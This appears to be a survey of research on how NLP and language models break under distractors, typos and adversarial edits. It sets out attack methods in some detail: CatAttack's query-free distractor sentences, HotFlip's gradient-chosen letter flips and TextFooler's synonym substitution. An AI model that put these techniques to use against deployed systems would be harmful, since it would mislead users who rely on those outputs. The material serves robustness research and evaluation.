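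Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, found that undirected automatic paraphrasing of SQuAD paragraphs caused no large increase in errors. They then deleted words one at a time to find the five that most affected the model's answer, and made the paraphrasing program avoid those words. With these directed edits, the F1 score on 1,000 questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55.

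Invalid edits may explain some of that fall. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the question asks who led the Broncos with 105 receptions, but the program's paraphrase leaves out the 105 receptions, a detail the question depends on. They also found that a paraphrase occasionally turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang next tried adversarial training to repair BiDAF. They generated a distractor for every training question using only the first three steps of AddSent, since paying people to correct them all would have cost too much. A model trained on both the original and altered examples scored 70.4 under AddSent, compared with 34.8 for one trained only on the originals. On ordinary questions, the two models scored almost the same, at 75.1 and 75.8 respectively.

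They then changed the test by moving the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and using new false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model's score dropped to 39.2, not far above the 34.3 of the model trained without distractors. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the original false answers, much as BERT learned a new shortcut from unbalanced HANS examples.

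A more general form of adversarial training did not solve the problem either. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports on a version of BERT trained against changes computed from its gradients. This model scored highest of those compared under AddSent and AddOneSent, but largely because it was better at ordinary questions. A model that drew on WordNet, a database of word meanings, lost the fewest points to distractors.

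### Irrelevant sentences in school maths

Large language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which might help them ignore a distracting sentence. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested this on maths word problems. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school questions, and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each. Varying the sentence's topic, the name in it and the size of its number produced a dataset of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC. They used a random sample of 4,000.

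In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The added sentence mentions that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Codex, an OpenAI model, then gave three different wrong answers under three prompting methods:

- $96 when the prompt included an example with worked steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting
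- $960 when the prompt had the model break the problem into smaller questions
- $192 when the model wrote a program to compute the answer

Only the $960 answer used the irrelevant 10, so a distractor can derail a calculation without entering it.

With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of original problems it solved under every distractor tested, was only 6%. The best basic prompting method reached 18%. Each problem had about 40 variants in the sample, so these figures would have been near zero if errors were independent. The errors clustered on some problems, but at least one distractor still caused an error on nearly every problem.

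Similarity to the question mattered here too. Chain-of-thought accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence shared the problem's topic and 80.7% when it did not. Naming a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than naming a stranger. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

The choice of problems somewhat exaggerates the harm from distracting sentences. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise.

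Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its average accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% and its worst-case accuracy from 6% to 15%. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised them to 88.1% and 30%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably.

Other researchers extended the method. In GSM-NoOp, a variant of a template-based maths test, adding an irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of linked quantities so they could control the number of distractors in each. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy even on problems unlike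 the training set. This is a better result than Jia and Liang's, and it suggests that models can learn more from such training than the position and wording of the distractor.

### CatAttack: from a search to a fixed rule

The templates in GSM-IC did not depend on how a model responded. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) used an attack to find distractors and then turned the results into a rule. The attack, CatAttack, targeted DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Running R1 thousands of times would have been slow and expensive, so CatAttack searched for distractors using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company.

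For each maths problem, GPT-4o added text before or after the question, V3 answered, and another model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times. The researchers began with 2,000 problems and discarded the 382 that V3 got wrong without added text. The attack found an adversarial example for 574 of the remaining 1,618, a success rate of 35%.

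Chance could account for some of these successes, since even a model with a 2% error rate per attempt would fail at least once in 20 attempts about 33% of the time. The search also started only from problems that V3 had solved, so it could not record cases where a wrong answer became right.

R1 gave a wrong answer to 114 of the 574 altered problems, so about 20% of the attacks transferred. The researchers checked these 114 by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original problem. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so just under half of the apparent failures were genuine.

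Rajeev and colleagues then picked out three additions that did not depend on the problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Anyone can add these sentences to any maths problem without running a model, so the attack produced a rule-based transformation. The researchers tried the transformation on 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the sentences, and it failed under at least one of the three in 4.5% of cases. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs failed under at least one in 8.0% of cases, about 2.8 times its normal error rate.

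The threefold increase for R1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because R1 had three chances to fail, one with each added sentence. If the chance of error on one attempt is 1.5%, three independent attempts with no added text would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for each sentence are more informative. R1's error rate doubled with the suggested answer and rose by a factor of 1.7 with the savings advice, but did not change with the cat fact. These increases are also uncertain because there were so few errors.

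A reader could also take the suggested answer as a hint, so it is not strictly irrelevant. R1 answered 61 to one geometry problem without the hint. With the hint, its reasoning led to contradictions and referred to the suggested figure of around 175, which it then gave as its answer. Its response grew from 2,346 tokens (words or word fragments) to 16,420. Across the test, 16% of R1's responses at least doubled in length, so a distractor can make a model more expensive to run even when the answer is right.

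### Answers that flip while the average stays still

Experiments that use only questions a model already answers correctly cannot show whether a distractor sometimes helps. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured both improvements and declines. They placed 10,000 tokens of random made-up words, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", in a message before each question. The text had no meaning, so it could not supply a false answer or give a hint.

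They used four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark. It answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different nonsense passages. For question i, the change in accuracy is:

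Δᵢ = (accuracy with nonsense) − (accuracy without it)

Gains and losses can cancel in the average of Δᵢ, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated instability, the average of the absolute value |Δᵢ|. If one question goes from 20 correct answers out of 20 to 10, and another goes from 10 to 20, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 percentage points. A third measure is the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses.

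Sampling alone would make the last two measures positive, because a model that sometimes errs will rarely get exactly the same score in two sets of 20 attempts. The researchers estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without the nonsense, then subtracted it. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for two OpenAI models with reasoning turned off.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5: average change | GPT-5.5: instability | GPT-5.5: loss in worst tenth | GPT-5.4: average change | GPT-5.4: instability | GPT-5.4: loss in worst tenth |
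|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 | −1.5 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| SimpleQA | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

The nonsense changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4, but on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on average. To check this, the researchers chose the worst questions using half of the attempts and measured the loss on the other half; the loss was 29 points. Some other models were much less stable. For example, Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst tenth of GPQA.

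Some of the flips were on very easy questions. GPT-5.4 correctly worked out 22 / 2 + 9 without the nonsense but answered 19 with it. Another answer changed from wrong to right. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, but it correctly chose E when the nonsense was added.

The questions that flipped differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00 across the eight models tested. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because when each model's attempts were split in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. AddSent's sentences, by contrast, transferred well between models, probably because they exploited the word matching that the models had in common, whereas meaningless text disturbs each model differently.

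The affected questions are also hard to predict. Ambiguous wording did not make a flip more likely. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but this uncertainty gave almost no indication of whether the change would help or hurt.

Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even the lowest reasoning setting sharply cut GPT-5.4's instability and brought it close to GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce the loss in the worst tenth for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, though it still sometimes answered a different question or applied the wrong rule. Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to flip some answers.

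Meaningful distractors can still lower the average. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested older reasoning models on 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with unrelated chat histories and 38.3% with distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question. The overall score is a harmonic mean across the datasets, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. An ordinary average still falls by about 29% with the question-like distractors.

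Distractors also reduce reasoning models' accuracy on maths problems in Bangla, by 14 to 20 points according to *DAGGER* (2026). A small standard model lost up to 41 points. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens per problem.

Newer models seem to handle relevant-looking distractors better, at least in formal logic. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distractors to logic problems, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most of the other models. Answers again changed in both directions, but more often from right to wrong.

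## Spelling errors, random and chosen

The distractors in SQuAD and GSM-IC added text without changing the original. Typing errors change the words themselves, though people can read most of them without trouble. Rule-based transformations and adversarial attacks can also make identical typing errors, which allows a close comparison of the two methods.

### Misspellings in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave misspelt French, German and Czech to systems that translate into English. They wrote four rules, shown here on the word "noise":

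- swap two neighbouring letters ("nosie")
- shuffle every letter except the first and last ("nisoe")
- shuffle all the letters ("iones")
- replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide")

They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' essays. They substituted a misspelling for every word that had one, which changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts.

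The usual score for translation is BLEU, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Nematus, a leading system of the time, scored 34.2 on clean German, 3.4 with swapped letters, 0.6 with keyboard typos and 10.7 with natural errors.

This noise was very heavy because the rules altered nearly every word. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested lighter noise on a newer type of system. Misspelling 2.4% of the German words lowered BLEU from 34.2 to 32.7, and misspelling 9.7% lowered it to 27.9.

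Belinkov and Bisk then trained a system on misspelt text to see whether it would learn to handle spelling errors. The table gives its BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Fully shuffled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
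| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Shuffled, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise gave little protection against another, except that training on words with shuffled letters helped with swapped letters. None of the three artificial rules in the table helped with natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, two kinds of error that their rules did not produce.

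Karpukhin and colleagues got a better result by adding random deletions and insertions to the training noise. On the most heavily misspelt German text, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the misspellings, while the score on clean text fell by only 0.7. Leaving deletions out of the mixture lowered BLEU by 8.4 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Artificial noise can therefore protect against real errors if it resembles them. Training with this noise did not improve translations of Reddit posts, which differ from standard text more in vocabulary and style than in spelling.

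Spellchecking only partly fixed the problem. Google Translate scored 38.7 on clean German and 18.6 on German with natural errors. Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spellchecker raised the lower score to 25.0, but the same procedure reduced the Czech score from 12.3 to 11.2.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words and fragments from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. The tokeniser then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

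Suppose that the list of merges includes these seven, which are invented for illustration:

1. e + x → ex
2. ex + p → exp
3. a + i → ai
4. ai + n → ain
5. ain + s → ains
6. l + ains → lains
7. exp + lains → explains

All seven merges apply to "explains", turning it into a single token. If a typist hits "k" instead of "l", the first five merges still apply to "expkains", but no merge joins "k" to either neighbour, so the word becomes three tokens, "exp", "k" and "ains". A real tokeniser might split the word differently.

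The model represents each token by a list of numbers that it learned in training. "Explains" appeared in many training sentences, but the three fragments of the misspelled word rarely if ever appeared in a row, so the model must infer the word from context. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added keyboard typos to a maths problem, which increased its length from 48 tokens to 63. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, changed its answer from the correct 14 to 4.

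Added length alone does not explain these failures. Zhu and colleagues examined 4,160 cases in which one of four open models had answered correctly before the typos. They measured fragmentation as the number of new tokens relative to the length of the original prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and nearly tripled them when the change in length was held constant. Inserting fillers such as "um", which add familiar tokens, had almost no effect.

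Their direct experiment was less conclusive. On 500 maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with keyboard typos and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fragmentation also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Errors imitating those of text-scanning software broke up words more than swapped letters did, but hardly changed a larger Llama model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen those fragments before.

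Models that read letters directly can fail too. The French system in the table above had no tokeniser of this kind, but it had learned to recognise sequences of up to six letters, and a misspelling disrupts those. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that models reading letters or word fragments were more vulnerable to attack than models with a fixed list of whole words. A whole-word model usually turns any misspelling into the same "unknown word" token, so an attacker can do little more than hide the word from the model. If the model reads smaller units, each misspelling produces a different input, and the attacker has more options.

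### HotFlip: using gradients to choose a letter

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which letters to change. The attack targeted a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. The classifier labelled a sentence about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

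The attack relies on how the classifier stores text. Each letter position is a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the entry for the actual letter is 1 and the rest are 0. Let J be the model's loss, a measure of its error. The gradient ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ estimates how fast J would rise if the entry for b increased. Replacing a with b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is:

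ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every letter in every position. A text of 200 characters with a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single-letter changes, and testing each one would take a separate run. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step and extends them.

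Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change up to 10% of an article's characters, but not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to have at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, so the altered articles remained readable.

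Training on random errors gave little protection against chosen ones. HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of articles against the original classifier and on 95.6% against one trained on random letter changes. Training on HotFlip's own changes reduced the success rate to 69.3% and slightly improved accuracy on clean articles.

### Matched random and adversarial edits

In translation, the difference in damage between chosen and random edits depends on how many words change and what the attacker wants. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, edited every word they could. For German, gradient-chosen letter replacements lowered BLEU to 4.5 and random ones to 6.9. Random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones (4.7 against 4.9). With so many words edited, little translation quality remained under either method.

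Choosing the edits mattered much more when the attacker wanted a particular mistranslation, such as "psychopath" instead of "therapist". The paper also describes a real case in which police wrongly arrested a man after Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", apparently because it confused two words that differ by one character.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made a closer comparison by testing chosen and random edits at the same positions. In each of 300 Wikipedia passages, they picked 5% or 30% of the positions at random and replaced whole tokens instead of letters. At each position, the attack used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the model's loss the most, if any did. The control put a random token there instead.

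The loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Higher values mean worse predictions. The table shows three of the six models tested.

| Model | 5%, random | 5%, chosen | 30%, random | 30%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

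The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on the original passages. At the 5% rate, random tokens raised this by 0.89 and chosen tokens by 1.46. At 30%, the increases were 4.60 and 7.11, so the chosen tokens made the model slightly worse than a uniform guess over its 50,257 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.82. Random damage at the same positions therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the attack's effect, compared with about three quarters for the random distractors in SQuAD. The chosen tokens did more harm than the random ones in all six models at both rates.

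Most of the attack's advantage seems to come from trying candidates on the model. With a shortlist of one, which relies on the gradient estimate alone, the loss at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. Gradient estimates are only a rough guide to the true increase in loss, with a correlation of 0.61 in the German translation experiment. Chan and colleagues did not test a search over 50 random tokens, which would show how much the gradients contribute.

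These results may not carry over to current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest Qwen model tested has 1.5 billion parameters. The loss also appears to include the replaced tokens, which are hard to predict in any context, so part of the increase may not come from worse predictions of the other tokens. The experiment did not measure how often the models answered correctly. Choosing which tokens to replace, as well as what to replace them with, would probably do more damage.

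### Fourteen rules for everyday errors

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) argued for testing models with ordinary errors instead of attacks. They wrote 14 rules for altering text and applied them to five tasks: question classification, sentiment analysis, finding names, rating the similarity of two sentences, and question answering. They fine-tuned four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo) on clean text only. The table gives scores for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on question classification with at most one edit per question. RoBERTa scored 93.1 on the original questions.

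| Rule | Example of the change | RoBERTa's score |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | first → firsdt | 79.2 |
| Delete a letter | discovered → discovred | 78.9 |
| Replace with a neighbouring key | Minister → Monister | 76.3 |
| Swap two letters | language → lnaguage | 76.7 |
| Repeat a letter | hearts → heartts | 80.8 |
| Use a common misspelling | fluorescent → florescent | 60.5 |
| Change the case | octopus → OCTOPUS | 78.9 |
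| Delete a word | How much was a ticket → How much a ticket | 76.2 |
| Repeat a word | name → name name | 88.7 |
| Use synonyms | precious stone → valued rock | 73.2 |
| Add or remove a negation | is known → is not known | 90.3 |
| Confuse singular and plural verbs | does → do | 89.5 |
| Change the tense | are → were | 89.4 |
| Reorder words | most common eye color → common most color eye | 78.5 |

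One missing letter lowered RoBERTa's score by 14 points. Common misspellings lowered it by 33, but that rule works only on questions containing a word from Wikipedia's list of misspellings, so the two drops may have been measured on different sets of questions.

More errors did surprisingly little extra harm. RoBERTa lost 17.1 points on average with at most one letter edit per question and 18.9 with up to four. If the edits had acted independently, four would have lowered the score by about 52 points, so the failures probably cluster on fragile questions, as they did in Brittlebench.

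ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from letters, lost only 8.8 points from letter edits. But it started 8.3 points below RoBERTa, and both ended at 76.0, so its smaller loss may partly reflect its lower starting score.

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people to judge altered texts. For the letter edits and the three mildest word edits, 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. For word deletion, synonyms, negation and reordering, only 39% were still meaningful and consistent with the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% were no longer meaningful.

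Before testing the models, the researchers corrected or removed bad examples for three of those four rules, spending about a minute per example. They did not do this for reordered words, so some of the errors recorded for that rule are probably false positives.

### How well the case for rules holds up

Moradi and Samwald gave three main reasons to prefer rules: they imitate errors people really make, they do not require access to the model's internals, and a program can apply them without human help.

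Users are unlikely to type "mooP" by chance, so the argument from realism is partly sound, though rare errors can also matter, as the Facebook arrest shows. But Belinkov and Bisk's results show that a plausible rule can also miss most real errors, and the problem is worse outside English. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Koreans type individual letters that combine into syllable blocks. Real typos therefore occur inside a block, and rules that edit whole characters cannot produce them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that most typo studies concentrate on English and pay little attention to errors specific to Japanese.

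The argument about access applies only to white-box attacks. Pruthi and colleagues attacked a BERT sentiment classifier by trying single-letter edits and checking its predictions. One edit per review reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Because the attack could try every allowed edit, 45.8% is the exact worst-case accuracy for one edit, not just an upper bound on it. Attackers can also reuse white-box results, as *White-to-Black* (2019) describes, by training a black-box attack on examples that HotFlip generated. A rule mainly saves queries, since a review with ten editable words can have more than a thousand single-letter variants.

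A program's ability to generate valid tests unaided depends more on the type of edit than on whether a rule or an attack produces it. Moradi and Samwald's letter edits usually preserved the meaning, and so did HotFlip's. Word edits are a problem for both rules and attacks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to replace words under strict limits on meaning, it found adversarial examples for only 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

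Narrower rules are one way to avoid this problem. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tests models compressed to use less memory. It adopts Moradi and Samwald's word-deletion rule but mainly removes filler words such as "actually".

### Typos in current models

Recent models still lose accuracy when their prompts contain typing errors. Zhu and colleagues altered one letter in 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school maths). On GSM8K, the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the unaltered questions, 70.6% with keyboard typos, 56.9% with swapped letters and 84.0% with fillers.

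They also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off and at high effort. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | No reasoning: clean | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters | High effort: clean | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
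| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning did not help, although it had made GPT-5.4 more stable when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added nonsense before a question. The evidence is too weak to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos. Each benchmark figure comes from 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, and the difference between the two averages for keyboard typos is about as large as its margin of error. A later section covers Brittlebench's typo tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

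Some of the maths failures may also be false positives. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the right answer. Zhu and colleagues found that a correct answer became wrong in 77% of cases when the swap changed a number and 33% when it did not. They treat this as evidence that models fail when typos destroy information that appears nowhere else in the prompt. But if the altered number still looks valid, even a careful reader cannot recover the original, so the edit is not label-preserving. This explanation fits the larger Llama model's results, where swapping letters lowered the score by 16 points on GSM8K and not at all on BoolQ.

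Altered numbers explain only part of the effect. A third of the answers changed without any number being altered, and GPT-5.4 lost accuracy to keyboard typos on the three benchmarks that involve little arithmetic.

Correcting the prompt before the model answers can introduce new errors. With Llama 3.1 8B, a spellchecker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard typos on BoolQ but made results worse for swapped letters, because it replaced some misspellings with the wrong words. Having the model correct the prompt reduced its BoolQ accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

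### Correcting the average shift

An alternative is to correct the model's output. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that random errors can push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Let M(x) be one such value for the input x, and let δ be a random perturbation. The perturbation-induced bias is the average shift:

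B(x) = E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score M is above zero. A clean prompt scores +1, but typos lower the score by 1.5 on average, to −0.5, and the answer becomes "no". Adding 1.5 to the score would restore the right answer, but it would also raise another clean prompt from −1 to +0.5 and turn a correct "no" into a wrong "yes".

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that shows why the average shift matters. If C is the largest average shift over m inputs and V is an upper limit on the variance of the shifts, then with probability at least 1 − φ no input's value moves by more than:

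ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

Making the model's responses less variable reduces V, but the bound cannot fall below C, so the correction aims to reduce C. A constant correction often failed, so the researchers also fitted a linear formula that predicts the shift from the model's internal features. This requires access to the weights and a set of clean examples, but not the correct answers.

The formula was tested on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only classification tasks on which perturbations had already reduced accuracy. The text edits included keyboard typos, invisible or look-alike characters and added markup, so the results do not isolate the effect of spelling errors.

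| Model | Accuracy lost to text edits | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The correction substantially reduces accuracy on clean prompts. Llama regained about two thirds of a 21% loss, or roughly 14% of its original accuracy, but lost 16% on prompts without errors. By the same rough calculation, the gains offset the losses for all three models only when about half of the prompts contain errors. Results also varied widely between tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe an adjustment that can reduce the loss on clean prompts, but it also reduces the gains on altered ones somewhat.

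The method targets average-case accuracy by correcting for the average shift. This offers no guarantee against an attacker, who looks for edits whose effects differ from the average.

In preliminary results for longer answers, text edits reduced Qwen's score on GSM8K by 34 points. Correcting an early layer of the network recovered about two thirds of that loss, but correcting a late layer made the score worse.

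## TextFooler and the validity of synonym attacks

Synonym attacks are harder to judge than typing errors, because a new word can change the right answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler, the synonym attack that changed "Perfect" to "Spotless". They reported that it cut BERT's accuracy from around 90% to around 10% on most datasets. Other researchers checked the altered texts and reached different conclusions about how many of the new answers were wrong.

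### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's confidence in each label as well as the label itself. It first deletes each word in turn and measures how far confidence in the correct label Y falls. If F_Y(X) is that confidence for the text X, and X∖w is the text without the word w, the importance of w is:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If deleting w flips the answer to another label Z, the attack also adds the rise in confidence in Z, F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X), to the word's score. With only two labels, this rise equals the fall in confidence in the original label, so the score doubles.

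The attack sorts the words by importance and skips common ones such as "the" and "when". It then replaces one word at a time, as in the "Spotless" example, keeping the most damaging synonym until the label flips. It finds synonyms by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers trained to be similar for words with similar meanings. For each word, it takes at most 50 candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the text's meaning too much according to a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder. If several synonyms flip the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the text closest to its original meaning.

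One of Jin and colleagues' examples starts from the negative review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose, using scores invented for illustration, that the classifier is 90% confident the review is negative, and that its confidence falls to 60% without "contrived", 70% without "totally" and 80% without "situations". If no other word matters more, the attack starts with "contrived". None of its synonyms flips the label, but "engineered" lowers confidence to 75%, so the attack keeps it. Replacing "totally" with "fully" then lowers confidence to 60%, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 45%. The review now reads "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." It is still negative, but the classifier now labels it positive.

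### BERT's accuracy under the attack

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% | 1,134 |
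| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI (sentence inference) | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2% | 78 |

Ranking words by importance matters a lot. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still scored 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. Random word choice caused only 16% to 35% of the full attack's drop in score, whereas random distractors in SQuAD caused about three quarters. The random version still used BERT to pick each replacement, so a purely rule-based edit would probably have lowered scores even less.

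Jin and colleagues had native English speakers check 100 altered film reviews that had fooled an older type of network and 100 altered SNLI pairs that had fooled BERT, with two judges for each task. The judges rated the grammar of the altered texts only slightly lower than that of the originals, at 4.01 against 4.22 out of 5 for the reviews and 4.27 against 4.50 for the SNLI pairs. They gave the altered and original texts the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. They also rated each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original, and the averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI pairs.

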